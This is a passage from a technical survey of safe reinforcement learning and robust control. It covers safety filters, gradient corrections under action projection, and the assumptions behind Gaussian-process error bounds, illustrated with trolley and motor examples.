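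Brändle, Chatzikiriakos and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bounded Noise*, do not assume a known bound on the noise. For many nonlinear systems with unbounded noise, their method builds a set that contains the true parameters with high probability, provided that large noise values are about as rare as under a normal distribution. A robust controller designed for this set therefore has a probabilistic guarantee.

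### A Gaussian process over controller parameters

In *Learning safety in model-based Reinforcement Learning using MPC and Gaussian Processes*, Airaldi, De Schutter and Dabiri (2022) object that the method of Zanon and Gros is computationally practical only with a linear model that stays fixed during learning. Like Zanon and Gros, they use a predictive controller as the policy, but they estimate directly which parameter settings are safe, without modelling the disturbances.

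After each episode, their algorithm records the controller's parameters θ and the worst value that each constraint reached, with positive values for violations. A Gaussian process for each constraint learns how the worst value depends on θ. The next setting must satisfy

μ(θ) + 1.28 σ(θ) ≤ 0

where the factor 1.28 corresponds to a predicted safety probability of β = 90%. If the process predicts that the trolley will stop 5 cm before the end of the track with a standard deviation of 3 cm, the algorithm may try the setting. With a standard deviation of 4 cm it may not. If no setting qualifies, the algorithm lowers β until one does.

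They tested this on a simulated quadrotor with ten states in altitude-dependent wind. All eight physical parameters in the controller's model were wrong by about 20%, and the algorithm could adjust only two of them and a safety margin. One version of the method started with no data and the other with five data points from earlier simulations. Over 50 episodes, averaged over 100 simulations, they had 57% and 64% fewer episodes with violations than the same learning algorithm without the safety constraint. Their performance also converged faster, but remained about 20% worse than a controller with a perfect model.

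Violations became less frequent but still occurred. With no prior data, the algorithm had to lower β substantially in the first episodes, when a real machine would be most at risk. The requirement applies to each constraint separately, so even at 90%, an episode with five independent constraints would be free of violations only 59% of the time. The method also assumes that θ alone determines whether an episode is safe, which requires the task to start and end in the same way each time. Its advantage is that it needs no disturbance set or accurate model, so it can tune controllers for which nobody has a robust design.

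In *Probabilistically safe and efficient model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Airaldi, De Schutter and Dabiri (2025) moved the safety condition into the controller's own optimisation. The controller draws many disturbance sequences at random and searches for a plan that satisfies a barrier condition under all of them. The resulting guarantee is probabilistic and requires known dynamics and independent samples of the disturbance sequences. It also assumes that the optimisation has a solution at every step, which can be proved for a robust controller with a valid disturbance set.

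## How a safety filter changes what the policy learns, from 2020

When the trolley's policy proposes 0.4 and the filter applies 0.2, the learning algorithm observes the cost and next state of an action that the policy did not choose. In 2020, Gros and colleagues asked whether a policy can still learn the best safe behaviour under these conditions. In state x the policy proposes π(x), and the filter solves

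minimise ½ |u − π(x)|² over all u in the safe set S(x)

The solution π⊥(x) is the policy's proposed action projected onto the safe set. It is safe whatever the policy proposes, so only performance is in question. Gros and colleagues advise against projection for Q-learning but keep it for policy gradient methods, where they change how the algorithm computes the gradient.

### The nearest safe action and the cheapest one

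In Q-learning, if the action with the lowest estimated Q is unsafe, the filter replaces it with the nearest safe one, which need not be the cheapest. Suppose a machine has two motors on one power supply, so that u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1, and that in the current state

Q(u) = (u₁ − 1)² + 9 (u₂ − 1)²

Without the limit, the best action would be (1, 1), at no cost. The nearest safe action is (0.5, 0.5), which costs 0.25 + 2.25 = 2.5. The cheapest safe action is (0.1, 0.9), which costs only 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.9. Holding back the second motor is nine times as expensive, but the projection measures only distance and cuts both motors equally. (The trolley has a single action, so the problem cannot arise there as long as Q has only one valley.)

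Gros and colleagues recommend minimising Q directly over S(x). If the learned Q is exact for all safe actions, this gives the best safe policy, because a better one would need a safe action with a lower Q in some state, and the minimisation already selects the lowest.

The algorithm must apply the same restriction to safe actions when it computes the value of the next state during learning, and the restriction must stay in place after training. The data contain only safe actions, so the learned Q is unreliable for unsafe ones and may have its minimum at one of them. The robust predictive controller that Zanon and Gros used as a policy in 2019 already works this way, because it minimises its estimate of Q within the tightened limits.

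The drawback is computation. Lin and Xu (2026), in *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters*, point out that minimising Q over the safe set is generally a nonconvex problem, which may require a global search within each time step. They keep the projection but change how it measures distance, minimising

(u − π(x))ᵀ W (u − π(x))

where W is the matrix of second derivatives of Q at the proposal. For the two motors, W has 2 and 18 on its diagonal, and the weighted projection finds (0.1, 0.9). It is exact whenever Q is quadratic in the action. Otherwise, the loss in Q is at most L D³/(3μ³), where L limits how fast the curvature changes, μ² is the smallest curvature and D is the largest weighted distance from the proposal.

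The bound assumes that Q curves the same way throughout the relevant region. A learned Q may not, so Lin and Xu add training terms that encourage this. Their safe set contains every action whose next state satisfies the constraint, so their safety proof also requires at least one such action at every step. The example of the car 20 metres from the wall shows that there may be no such action.

### The correction matrix M

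If a policy with parameters θ is deterministic, meaning that it always proposes the same action in the same state, the gradient of its total cost J is

∇J = E[ ∇π(x) · ∇A(x, π(x)) ]

The advantage A(x, u) = Q(x, u) − V(x) is the extra cost of taking action u once instead of following the policy. The first factor in the formula is how the action changes with the parameters, and the second is how the cost changes with the action. With a filter, the machine receives π⊥(x) instead of π(x), so the formula must use the gradient of π⊥.

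To find it, consider the constraints that are active at the projected action, meaning that they hold with equality there. Write them as s(u) = 0, with gradients ∇s. The projected action u satisfies

u − π + ∇s μ = 0 and s(u) = 0

where μ contains one positive multiplier per active constraint. Now shift the proposal by a small amount dπ. The action and the multipliers shift by du and dμ, which satisfy

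H du + ∇s dμ = dπ and ∇sᵀ du = 0

Here H is the identity matrix plus a term for the curvature of the constraints. The second equation means that the action can move only along the boundary. Let the columns of N be perpendicular unit vectors along the boundary, so that du = N n for some n. Multiplying the first equation by Nᵀ removes dμ, because Nᵀ∇s = 0, and leaves NᵀHN n = Nᵀ dπ. Therefore

du = M dπ, with M = N (NᵀHN)⁻¹ Nᵀ

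and the correct gradient is

∇J = E[ ∇π(x) · M(x) · ∇A⊥(x, π⊥(x)) ]

where A⊥ is the advantage for the policy and filter together. If no constraint is active, M is the identity. If the constraints leave no freedom at all, M is zero. The derivation requires the gradients of the active constraints to be linearly independent, and it ignores the rare states in which the proposal lies exactly on the boundary.

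For flat constraints, H is the identity and M reduces to NNᵀ, which removes the part of dπ perpendicular to the boundary. The filter cancels that part before it reaches the machine, so the next state and the cost stay the same. The derivative of the cost in that direction is therefore zero.

With the two motors, raising both proposals from 1 to 1.1 leaves the applied action at (0.5, 0.5), whereas raising only the first gives (0.55, 0.45). The gradient of Q at (0.5, 0.5) is (−1, −9), which M maps to (4, −4), so the policy should shift power from the first motor to the second. At (0.1, 0.9) the gradient is (−1.8, −1.8), which M maps to zero, so learning stops at the safe action with the lowest Q.

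A curved boundary also changes how far the applied action moves when the proposed action shifts sideways. If the safe set is a disc and the proposed action lies two radii from the disc's centre, a small sideways shift in the proposal moves the applied action half as far.

Leaving out M biases the gradient, which matters because the same parameters determine the action in many states. Suppose the trolley's policy proposes the same action θ everywhere. Half the time the trolley is at 0.8, where the filter permits at most 0.1 and the cost is (u − 0.3)². Otherwise it is at the centre, where the cost is (u − 0.2)². If only these immediate costs count, the best choice is θ = 0.2, with a total cost of 0.04 for the two positions. Without M, the algorithm computes the gradient at 0.8 as if raising θ would reduce the cost there, so it raises θ to 0.4, where the opposing slope at the centre balances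 this gradient. The trolley at 0.8 still receives 0.1, but the action at the centre is now too large and the total cost has doubled to 0.08.

### Exploration at a limit

The algorithm also has to estimate ∇A, which it does by trying actions slightly different from the policy's own. *Bias Correction in Deterministic Policy Gradient Using Robust MPC* (Bahari Kordabad, Nejatbakhsh Esfahani and Gros, 2021) shows that a filter can bias this step too. If the trolley's policy proposes exactly the permitted 0.1 and exploration adds or subtracts 2 cm, the filter reduces every positive deviation to 0, leaving deviations of −2 cm and 0, which average −1 cm.

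The standard method fits a straight line through the origin to the extra cost as a function of the deviation. If the deviations average zero, an error in the estimated value of the state cancels out. Otherwise, the error tilts the line and changes the gradient. In two or more dimensions, the exploration must also be equally strong in every direction.

The remedy is to tighten constraints again. The policy is itself a predictive controller, and the researchers tighten its limits by the exploration radius. The trolley's controller would then choose at most 0.08, which leaves room for deviations of 2 cm in both directions. For nonlinear constraints the tightening is only approximate, so a projection still corrects any remaining violations. The researchers prove that the bias disappears as the exploration radius shrinks to zero. In a simulation with one state, the tightened controller's gradient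 was very close to the true one, while the ordinary controller's was clearly biased, though they note that the bias does not necessarily reduce performance much in that example.

### Probability mass on the boundary

A stochastic policy draws each proposal from a distribution π_θ(u | x), and the filter projects the draw. Suppose the trolley is at 0.8 and the proposals are normally distributed with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.1. About 31% of them exceed the permitted maximum of 0.1, and the filter changes each of these to exactly 0.1. Almost a third of the probability then falls on a single point, so the applied actions have no ordinary probability density.

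This is a problem because the usual gradient contains the score, the derivative of the logarithm of the density with respect to θ. Gros and colleagues prove that the algorithm does not need the density of the applied actions. If u_s is the proposed action and u the applied one, then

∇J = E[ ∇ log π_θ(u_s | x) · A⊥(x, u) ]

The algorithm computes the score (the gradient of the policy's log-probability) for the action that the policy proposed, but estimates the value of the action that the machine received. This works because the policy's parameters affect only how likely each proposal is, and the filter's output for a given proposal does not depend on them. The proof replaces the filter's projection with a smooth, invertible approximation, for which the applied action and the proposal have the same score. It then takes the limit as the approximation approaches the true projection.

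In the trolley example, suppose the cost falls by the same amount for every extra centimetre of movement to the right. Raising the mean proposal by 1 cm raises the average applied action by 0.69 cm, because the filter blocks 31% of proposals. The rule gives this value, but an algorithm that scored the applied action as if it came from the normal distribution would get about 0.55 cm, which is a fifth too low.

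### Filters built on robust predictive control

These results assume that the designer can write down S(x), whereas a predictive filter defines it implicitly, through the existence of a backup plan. Gros and colleagues extend both results to this case. They also allow the filter's objective to include a term φ for the quality of the backup plan:

minimise ½ |u − π(x)|² + φ

For a stochastic policy, the rule holds unchanged if φ does not depend on θ. For a deterministic policy, φ may depend on θ, but the gradient formula then needs extra terms. Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter has no φ, so both corrections apply to it directly wherever the projection meets the regularity conditions. Designing the backup plan to imitate the learned policy would make φ depend on θ, and the simple scoring rule would no longer be valid.

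Gros and colleagues tested the stochastic case in simulation. At each step, the system rotates a two-dimensional state by 20°, then adds the action and random noise of size at most 0.1. The state starts at a distance of 1 from the origin, the maximum allowed. The filter plans ten steps ahead, and its φ, the task cost of the rest of the plan, does not depend on θ. The algorithm learns a linear policy's feedback matrix and two reference points, eight numbers in all, from 30 batches of 20 steps.

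The paper shows how the parameters, trajectories and cost change during learning. It does not compare the result with an uncorrected gradient or with the best safe policy, so the simulation illustrates the rule but does not show how much the rule helps.

The filter in this simulation does not have a valid tube, as a short calculation that is not in the paper shows. Its model rotates the state by 25° instead of 20° and also stretches it by a factor of 1.1. For a state at distance |x| from the origin, this puts the prediction wrong by

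|x| · √(1 + 1.1² − 2 · 1.1 · cos 5°) ≈ 0.136 |x|

At |x| = 1, the model error is 0.136, and worst-case noise brings the total to 0.236. The first tube radius is 0.1, which covers the noise but none of the model error.

This does not necessarily take the state out of the permitted disc. If the planned state stays on the same side of the disc, the stretching makes the model pessimistic, and a state planned at 0.9 ends up at about 0.8 before noise. But the example does not limit the size of an action, so an action of about 1.9 can send the planned state to 0.9 on roughly the opposite side, and the real state can then end up outside the disc, at 1.14. Few policies would propose such an action, but a hard guarantee has to cover every action a policy could propose. The simulation is still a fair test of the gradient rule, which holds for whatever set the filter enforces, but it does not certify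 safety.

### The filter as part of the environment

A designer can also leave the learning algorithm unchanged and treat the filter as part of the system that the policy controls. The algorithm then records the proposed action with the resulting cost and next state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant, Gros and colleagues, 2025) compares this with making the filter part of the policy and proves that the best achievable performance is the same either way.

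For stochastic policies, they also prove that the two versions make identical updates at every step if the algorithm estimates only state values, as many do. Such an algorithm already scores the proposed action and evaluates the applied one, so it follows the 2020 rule without modification.

For deterministic policies, the two versions differ, but both suffer from what Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing, where different proposals lead to the same applied action. With the two motors, the filter turns (1, 1), (1.5, 1.5) and (3, 3) all into (0.5, 0.5). If the filter is part of the environment, a perfectly learned Q is the same for all three proposals, so it has no slope along the line through them. When the filter is instead part of the policy, M removes the slope in that direction.

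This can leave a policy stuck even though its gradient is correct. Suppose the trolley is at 0.8, the policy proposes 0.4 and the best action is −0.1. The filter applies 0.1 and would still apply 0.1 if the proposal were slightly smaller, so the gradient is zero and the policy learns nothing from this state. An imperfectly learned Q may have a small slope here by chance, which can get the policy unstuck, whereas M always removes the gradient in the perpendicular direction. In Markgraf and colleagues' experiments, deterministic policies had more trouble converging when the filter was part of the policy.

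A common remedy is to add a penalty w |u_s − u|² on the size of the filter's correction, which pulls the proposals back towards the safe set. The penalty also changes the optimum. In the earlier example with two trolley positions, a weight of 1 would move θ from 0.2 to 0.15 and raise the cost of the applied actions from 0.04 to 0.0425.

When the filter is treated as part of the policy, researchers usually add a penalty for unsafe proposals directly to the policy's training objective. The penalty is zero everywhere inside the safe set, so it can move a proposal only as far as the boundary. Markgraf and colleagues instead train a second network to predict all future penalties, which can also move proposals into the interior. With one of these two penalty methods, treating the filter as part of the policy performed at least as well as treating it as part of the environment, but took 3 to 12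 times as long to compute.

### The 2025 optimality theorem

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy trained with a suitable filter can do as well as the best policy that never violates the constraints. It argues against the view that filtering sacrifices performance, citing the 2020 paper as an example of that view.

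Their theorem concerns a perfect filter, which always returns a safe action and leaves every safe action unchanged. It may replace an unsafe action with any safe one, not necessarily the nearest. An action is safe if every possible next state lies in the viability kernel, the set of states from which failure can still be avoided. The theorem also assumes that training starts inside the kernel, that the costs are bounded, and that the system, the costs and the filter do not change over time.

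It then makes three statements:

- The system stays safe throughout training, whatever the learning algorithm does.
- An algorithm that provably converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges with the filter in place, as long as its other conditions, such as sufficient exploration, still hold.
- If a policy is within ε of the best performance achievable with the filter, then running it through the same filter gives a performance within ε of the best safe policy.

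The third statement follows from comparing two optimisations. With the filter, now written φ, the policy can propose any action a and the machine receives φ(x, a), whereas an ideal safe policy without the filter chooses directly from S(x). The filter passes every safe action and returns only safe ones, so the same actions can reach the machine in both cases. The lowest cost over all proposals therefore equals the lowest cost over S(x) in every state, and the two problems have the same optimal value.

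This agrees with the 2020 results. In the motor example, projection failed because Q-learning chose (1, 1) as if the filter did not exist. An algorithm that trains on proposals learns that (1, 1) has a cost of 2.5 after filtering, while (0.1, 0.9) passes the filter unchanged and has a cost of 0.9, so it proposes (0.1, 0.9). The advice against projection in Q-learning applies when the algorithm learns Q for the applied actions, minimises it without the constraint and then projects the result. Gros and colleagues attribute the loss of optimality to training that disregards the projection.

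The same reasoning limits the objection of Koller and colleagues. In their example, the system's state is a whole number, and it stayed at 0 because the policy kept proposing −1. A policy trained with the filter can learn that proposing −1 leaves the system at 0, while proposing 1 takes it to the best safe state.

The gradient corrections can still be necessary because the theorem establishes only that the best policy is still available. Training a deterministic policy may never reach it if the gradient is zero. The convergence results that Oh and colleagues cite cover cases such as Q-learning with a separate table entry for every state and action, but not deep neural networks in general.

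A bigger limitation is the assumption of a "perfect" filter, because predictive filters usually accept only part of the safe set, and training cannot recover the actions they reject. If the trolley's filter is designed for gusts of 20 cm but gusts never exceed 10 cm, it rejects any planned next position beyond 0.8, however long the policy trains. The proof still works for any fixed filter that keeps its own smaller set of states safe, but the optimum is then the best policy within that set.

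A filter that learns its model during training also violates the assumption that the filter stays the same. A filter that falls back on a stored plan violates it too, unless the algorithm treats the plan as part of the state.

Oh and colleagues experimented with a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of test problems. In one task the car had to reach a goal without touching four pillars or a surrounding wall, and in the other it had to circle quickly inside a wall. They trained a backup policy and built two filters from it. One filter uses a learned estimate of whether the car can stay safe. The other simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the backup policy, and accepts the action only if the car comes to a stop without a violation.

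Over five training runs per task, the simulating filter allowed no violations. The filter with the learned estimate allowed some, but both unfiltered methods had more. With either filter, final performance matched or exceeded that of the unfiltered methods.

The results support the claim that filtering need not reduce performance, but they do not test the theorem exactly, because neither filter is perfect and nobody knows how well the best safe policy would perform in these tasks. The simulating filter also made its predictions with a simulator of the same car, an advantage it would not have on a real machine.

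*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) applied the theorem to a humanoid robot with 29 joints, with a neural network trained to act as the filter. In a simulated walking task, the filter kept the robot safe 99.95% of the time, and the robot retained 97% of its unfiltered performance. Zhang and colleagues state that their network only approximates a perfect filter, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the controller that runs on the robot.

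## The assumptions behind Gaussian-process error bounds, from 2019

Koller and colleagues prove safety by assuming that the true function stays within βσ of the predicted mean for a known β, while Prajapat and colleagues assume a known bound on the function's RKHS norm. From 2019 on, several papers examined where these numbers come from and whether an engineer can know them.

### Two meanings of 99%

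A standard deviation describes one point at a time, but the safety proofs require a uniform error bound, which is a band that contains the function at every point at once.

Even for such a band, "with probability 99%" can mean two things. In the Bayesian sense, the unknown function is a random draw from the Gaussian process and, given the data, lies in the band with probability 99%. In the frequentist sense, the function is fixed and only the measurement noise is random. If the engineer repeated all the measurements on the same machine many times and computed a new band each time, at least 99% of the bands would contain the function.

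Suppose a factory builds 1,000 tracks, and ten of them have a draught so unusual that the band always misses it. A 99% Bayesian guarantee can still be correct because it averages over the tracks, but a 99% frequentist guarantee would be false because it has to hold for each track separately. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021) argue in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* that robust control needs a frequentist guarantee, since the engineer has one particular machine to keep safe. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) notes that a frequentist bound holds even if an adversary chooses the function, as long as the function's RKHS norm stays below the limit.

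### The RKHS norm

Every kernel k has its own space of functions, the reproducing kernel Hilbert space. The simplest functions in it are finite sums of kernel functions,

f(z) = α₁ k(z, z₁) + … + αₙ k(z, zₙ)

and the squared norm of such a sum is

‖f‖² = Σ αᵢ αⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ), summed over all i and j

The other functions in the space are limits of these sums. The norm is large if the function is large or varies quickly compared with the kernel. For the trolley's wind, with s = 5 cm and ℓ = 50 cm, a single smooth bump 8 cm high has a norm of 8/5 = 1.6. A wind that changes from +8 to −8 cm over 50 cm has a norm of at least 3.6. If the same change happens over 10 cm, the norm is at least 16.

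If a function's norm is at most B, its absolute value at z is at most B√k(z, z). With B = 2, the wind on the track is therefore at most 2·5 = 10 cm everywhere. This bound needs no data, so a learned band is useful only if it is narrower.

The space is also rather small. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*, point out that for the squared-exponential kernel it contains only analytic functions, which are so smooth that their values on any short interval determine them everywhere. A friction force with a kink at zero speed is not in the space, so no B is large enough for it.

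### The bound of 2021

Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe state that if ‖f‖ ≤ B, then with probability at least 1 − δ

|f(z) − μ(z)| ≤ β σ(z) for every z and every number of measurements, with

β = B + R √( log det(K + λ̄I) − 2 log δ )

The ingredients are:

- B, the designer's bound on the RKHS norm of f;
- R, a limit on the noise, whose tails may be no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R;
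- K, the matrix of kernel values between the data points, and I, the identity matrix;
- λ, the noise variance that the designer enters into the regression (the earlier formulas called it λ²), with λ̄ the larger of λ and 1;
- δ, the accepted probability that the band misses f somewhere.

The proof splits the error into two parts. The first is a gap of up to Bσ, which would remain even without noise because the number of measurements is finite. The second comes from the noise, and a concentration inequality by Chowdhury and Gopalan bounds it for all data sets at once. The determinant grows as data arrive, and β grows with it.

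Older bounds, by Srinivas and colleagues in 2010 and by Chowdhury and Gopalan in 2017, replace the determinant with the maximum information gain, which is the most information about f that any data set of the same size could provide. This quantity is hard to compute and makes the band very wide. The 2021 version uses the data actually collected, so it can be computed only after the measurements, which is early enough for designing a controller.

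Suppose the trolley has a single measurement at the centre. If B = 2, R = 1 cm, λ = 1 cm² and δ = 1%, then β = 2 + √(log 26 + 9.2), or about 5.5. The band extends 5.4 cm either side of the prediction at the centre and 27 cm at the ends of the track, where the trivial bound of 10 cm is much tighter. The designer can use both bounds, which limits the wind at the centre to between −10 and −2.3 cm.

The printed formula needs a correction when λ is below 1. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, restate it with R/√λ in place of R and with a larger determinant. The 2021 proof includes the factor 1/√λ at first but omits it later. For λ of 1 or more, the original formula is at least as conservative as the restated one.

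To test the bound, Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe generated 50 functions with a norm of 2 for each of two kernels. For every function, they drew 10,000 data sets of 50 noisy measurements. With the right kernel, the average β ranged from 4.2 for δ = 0.1 to 5.0 for δ = 0.0001, and the band contained the function every time. They had set λ to 0.5, for which the restated formula gives a larger β. For the squared-exponential kernel at δ = 0.01, it gives about 5.5 or more instead of 4.45. Since the narrower band still contained the functions, the bound seems to have some slack for functions like these. But the researchers warn that a random generator may never produce the functions for which a bound is tight.

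They also used the band in a robust predictive controller by Soloperto and colleagues. The system is a mass on a spring with an unknown friction force, and without learning, the controller has to allow for any force between −7 and 7. The researchers generated a friction force with a norm of 2, measured it at 100 random speeds with very little noise, and used the resulting band as the controller's disturbance set. This made the tightened state constraints much looser over the nine-step horizon. The controller's proof needed no changes and still holds whenever the band contains the true force, which by the theorem has a probability of at least 99.9%.

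Some of this gain comes from knowing the norm. The kernel in this example has s = 2, so a norm of 2 limits the force to between −4 and 4 before any measurement. The correction for small λ also matters more here. If λ was the true noise variance, 0.0001, the noise term in β should be at least 100 times larger than in the printed formula. The learned sets would then be wider, though probably still much narrower than ±7 where the data are dense.

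### Gaussian noise and the remaining δ

Gaussian noise in the training data can mislead the regression, and δ accounts for this risk. In the test with the squared-exponential kernel, reducing δ from 0.1 to 0.0001 raised β by only 16%. But β grows without limit as δ approaches zero, so the method cannot give a hard guarantee. A system with several states also needs a band for each state, and the values of δ add up.

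Noise that acts on the machine itself is a separate problem, because the band covers only the fixed function and not the random disturbance added to it. Suppose the trolley's gusts are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 cm, and the disturbance set is ±25 cm. At ten steps per second, a gust falls outside the set about once every two days on average. A larger set makes such gusts rarer but can't rule them out, because a normal distribution has no bounds. When the noise in the data has a known maximum, error bounds published from 2020 onwards can omit δ.

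### Why data cannot supply B

Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, explain why the norm bound is hard to obtain. Among all functions that pass exactly through a set of noise-free measurements, the one with the smallest norm is easy to compute. The true function has at least this norm, and possibly a far larger one, because it may contain extra ripples that are zero at every measured point. For example, if two noise-free wind measurements half a metre apart are +8 and −8 cm, B must be at least 3.6, but no number of further measurements would prove that 3.6, or any other value, is enough.

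Fiedler, Menn and colleagues looked for a way to derive B from engineering knowledge instead. The norm has many known formulas. For some kernels it is an integral over the function's frequencies that penalises high ones, and for others it is a weighted sum over basis functions. But the researchers found none that turns facts an engineer might have, such as a maximum force or slope, into a number for B in a realistic case. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe repeat this conclusion for control engineers and call assuming a known B a severe limitation.

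Choosing a very large B to be safe makes the band so wide that the controller cannot certify any new action. It is also impossible to tell which B counts as very large without knowing roughly what values are typical.

Several papers try to estimate the norm anyway. *PACSBO* (2024) drops the assumption that a tight bound is known and estimates the norm from data while tuning a controller. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately over-estimates it and proves safety guarantees for the resulting tuning algorithm. Wenzel and colleagues measure the function on finer and finer grids and extrapolate. Suppose the squared norm of the smoothest fit is 3 when the largest gap between data points is 40 cm, 3.5 at 20 cm and 3.75 at 10 cm. The values approach 4 as the gap shrinks to zero, so the estimated norm is 2. A second version of the method adds up estimated future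 increases to get an upper bound.

The theory behind this extrapolation requires the function to be somewhat smoother than membership in the space requires. It does not cover the squared-exponential kernel, the most common choice in control. It also holds only in the limit of ever finer grids, so a curve fitted to a few grids gives a well-founded estimate, not a proof. The measurements must be noise-free and safe to take anywhere. These conditions are met when a designer wants a fast approximation of an existing predictive controller, since a computer can evaluate the original at any point, but not when the measurements come from an unknown machine.

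### Fitted kernels

The theorem also assumes that the designer knows the right kernel, so it does not cover errors from fitting the kernel's parameters to data.

For the squared-exponential kernel, a length-scale that is too short is a milder error than one that is too long, because the space for a shorter length-scale contains every function in the space for a longer one. However, the same function has a different norm under each kernel, so B has to grow when the length-scale is too short. In one dimension, the norm can grow by up to the square root of the ratio of the length-scales, so a function with a norm of 2 at a length-scale of 0.5 can have a norm of up to 3.2 at 0.2. With six states and actions in total, the same error in every direction could multiply the norm by almost 16. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe are therefore not quite right to conclude that the bound holds without any change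 when the length-scale is too short. In their one-dimensional test with these two length-scales, though, the band held in every case with B unchanged.

A length-scale that is too long is more dangerous. When the true length-scale was 0.2 and the regression used 0.5, some functions left the band more often than δ allows:

| δ | Average β | Functions that broke the bound too often, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
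| 0.1 | 3.88 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 4.16 | 6 |
| 0.001 | 4.41 | 12 |
| 0.0001 | 4.64 | 13 |

β is lower than with the right kernel, so the wrong model is also more confident. The number of failures rises down the table because the band widens only slightly while the permitted failure rate falls a thousandfold. An engineer could easily make this mistake by fitting the length-scale to data from a calm part of the track and then driving into a gusty one.

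The results of the same test depended heavily on the choice of test functions. The researchers first generated functions as random sums of kernel functions, and none of these broke the bound too often. Failures appeared only when they combined basis functions of the space, which produces functions with sharper turns at the same norm.

They also proved a robust version of the theorem for a kernel that differs from the true one by at most ε̃ at any pair of points. For N measurements, this version raises λ by N·ε̃, enlarges σ and adds a term that grows with the magnitude of the measurements. No function left the resulting band in the problematic test.

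However, the average width of the robust band was about 95, measured from the mean to the edge. The functions had a norm of 2 and the kernel had k(z, z) = 1, so the trivial bound already limits them to between −2 and 2. A band nearly 50 times wider than that could not have failed to contain them, and it gives the controller no new information. The band is so wide because ε̃ is large. Kernels with length-scales of 0.2 and 0.5 differ by up to 0.59, so with 50 measurements the theorem raises λ from 0.5 to about 30. The researchers comment that the widths indicate "some conservatism". The robust version may be useful for much smaller errors in the kernel, but they did not test any.

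### A constant in place of β

Many control papers avoid these difficulties by setting β to a constant, usually 2, 3 or 4, as Koller and colleagues did in their experiments. This often works, but the proof no longer applies. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe add that nobody knows how to derive such a constant from properties of the real system, whereas B, R and δ at least have a clear meaning.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues measured how often β = 2 fails. They generated 100 functions with a norm of 10 and drew 10,000 data sets for each. On average, 2,727 of the 10,000 bands missed the function somewhere. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, so failures were common for some functions and rare for others. The test was a hard one for β = 2, because all the measurements came from between 0 and 1 but the band had to hold from −2 to 2. Far from the data, the band extended only about 2 either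 side of zero, while a function with a norm of 10 can be as far as 10 from zero.

They then ran SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes parameters by trial and tries only settings that the band marks as safe. The target was a single function, and each version ran 10,000 times:

| Choice of β | Runs that tried an unsafe setting |
|---|---|
| Constant, β = 2 | 2,862 |
| Theoretical formula, δ = 0.01, true norm | 0 |
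| Theoretical formula, δ = 0.01, norm assumed to be 2.5 | 1,338 |

The third row is the most worrying for practice because the designer departs from the theory in only one number, which nobody can check, and 13% of the runs are unsafe instead of at most 1%.

The researchers therefore recommend that safety not depend on B. Their own algorithm, LoSBO, uses a known limit L on how fast the function changes and a known maximum E of the noise. If a setting gives the measured value y and the function must stay above h, every setting within a distance of (y − E − h)/L is safe. With y = 5, h = 0, E = 1 and L = 2, that distance is 2. The guarantee is deterministic and does not involve the kernel. The Gaussian process is used only to choose which safe setting to try next. An engineer can sometimes derive L from physics, but estimating it from data brings back the old problem, because every measurement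 used for the estimate has to be safe.

### The Bayesian alternative

Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche avoid the RKHS norm altogether by assuming that the unknown function is a random draw from the Gaussian process. Their bound has the form

|f(z) − μ(z)| ≤ √β σ(z) + γ for every z, with β = 2 log(M/δ)

where M is the number of points in a fine grid over the region of interest. At each grid point the error is normally distributed, so it exceeds √β σ with a probability of at most δ/M. Adding up these probabilities gives at most δ for the whole grid. The term γ covers the points in between. It depends on how fast the function, the predicted mean and σ can change within one grid spacing.

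A finer grid increases β only logarithmically and makes γ as small as the designer likes. For the trolley with one measurement and δ = 1%, a spacing of a thousandth of a millimetre gives about two million grid points. Then √β is 6.2 and γ is less than a millimetre, so the band is about as wide as the frequentist one. The designer also needs a limit on the slope of f, which can come from physics or, with a further small probability of error, from the Gaussian process. In one of the paper's simulations, the Gaussian process overestimated the slope by a factor of 10 to 100, but this hardly mattered because γ contains the slope multiplied by the tiny grid spacing.

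The main argument for this approach is that it covers many more functions. With the squared-exponential kernel, the Gaussian process can come close to any continuous function, whereas the RKHS contains only analytic ones. The two assumptions are almost incompatible. Scampicchio and colleagues explain that a function drawn from a Gaussian process lies outside the RKHS of the same kernel with probability one, although the predicted mean always lies inside it.

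Fiedler and both groups of co-authors object that the machine is fixed, not drawn at random, and Wenzel and colleagues agree that a random function is often the wrong model for control. With a Bayesian δ of 1%, the band can fail every time for some machines. This kind of probability, which Theorem 4.6 of Wabersich and Zeilinger also uses, can still be a reasonable basis for a decision if the prior describes the designer's uncertainty well.

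The weakness of the Bayesian bound is that someone has to choose the prior. The bound replaces an unknown number B with an unknown probability distribution, and designers usually fit the distribution's parameters to the same data. In the first simulation of Lederer and colleagues, the unknown function was a fixed formula made of a sine and a smooth step, and they fitted the kernel to 81 measurements. The tracking error stayed within the rather cautious limits, but the stated 99% has no clear meaning for a function that was not drawn at random. *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche, 2021) partly addresses this weakness by fitting the kernel under constraints that make the prior agree with known limits on the function's derivatives. It also reports a test of the controller on a robotic manipulator.

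In their review, Scampicchio and colleagues acknowledge that uniform bounds depend on quantities that are usually unknown, such as the RKHS norm, and that designers typically choose β by rule of thumb. They still consider the resulting bands very useful in practice, because a careful choice gives a band that is narrow, adapts to the data and covers the whole domain. This is a fair description of how well such controllers perform, but the proof of the bounds does not apply when designers choose β this way.

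### Bounds for large data sets

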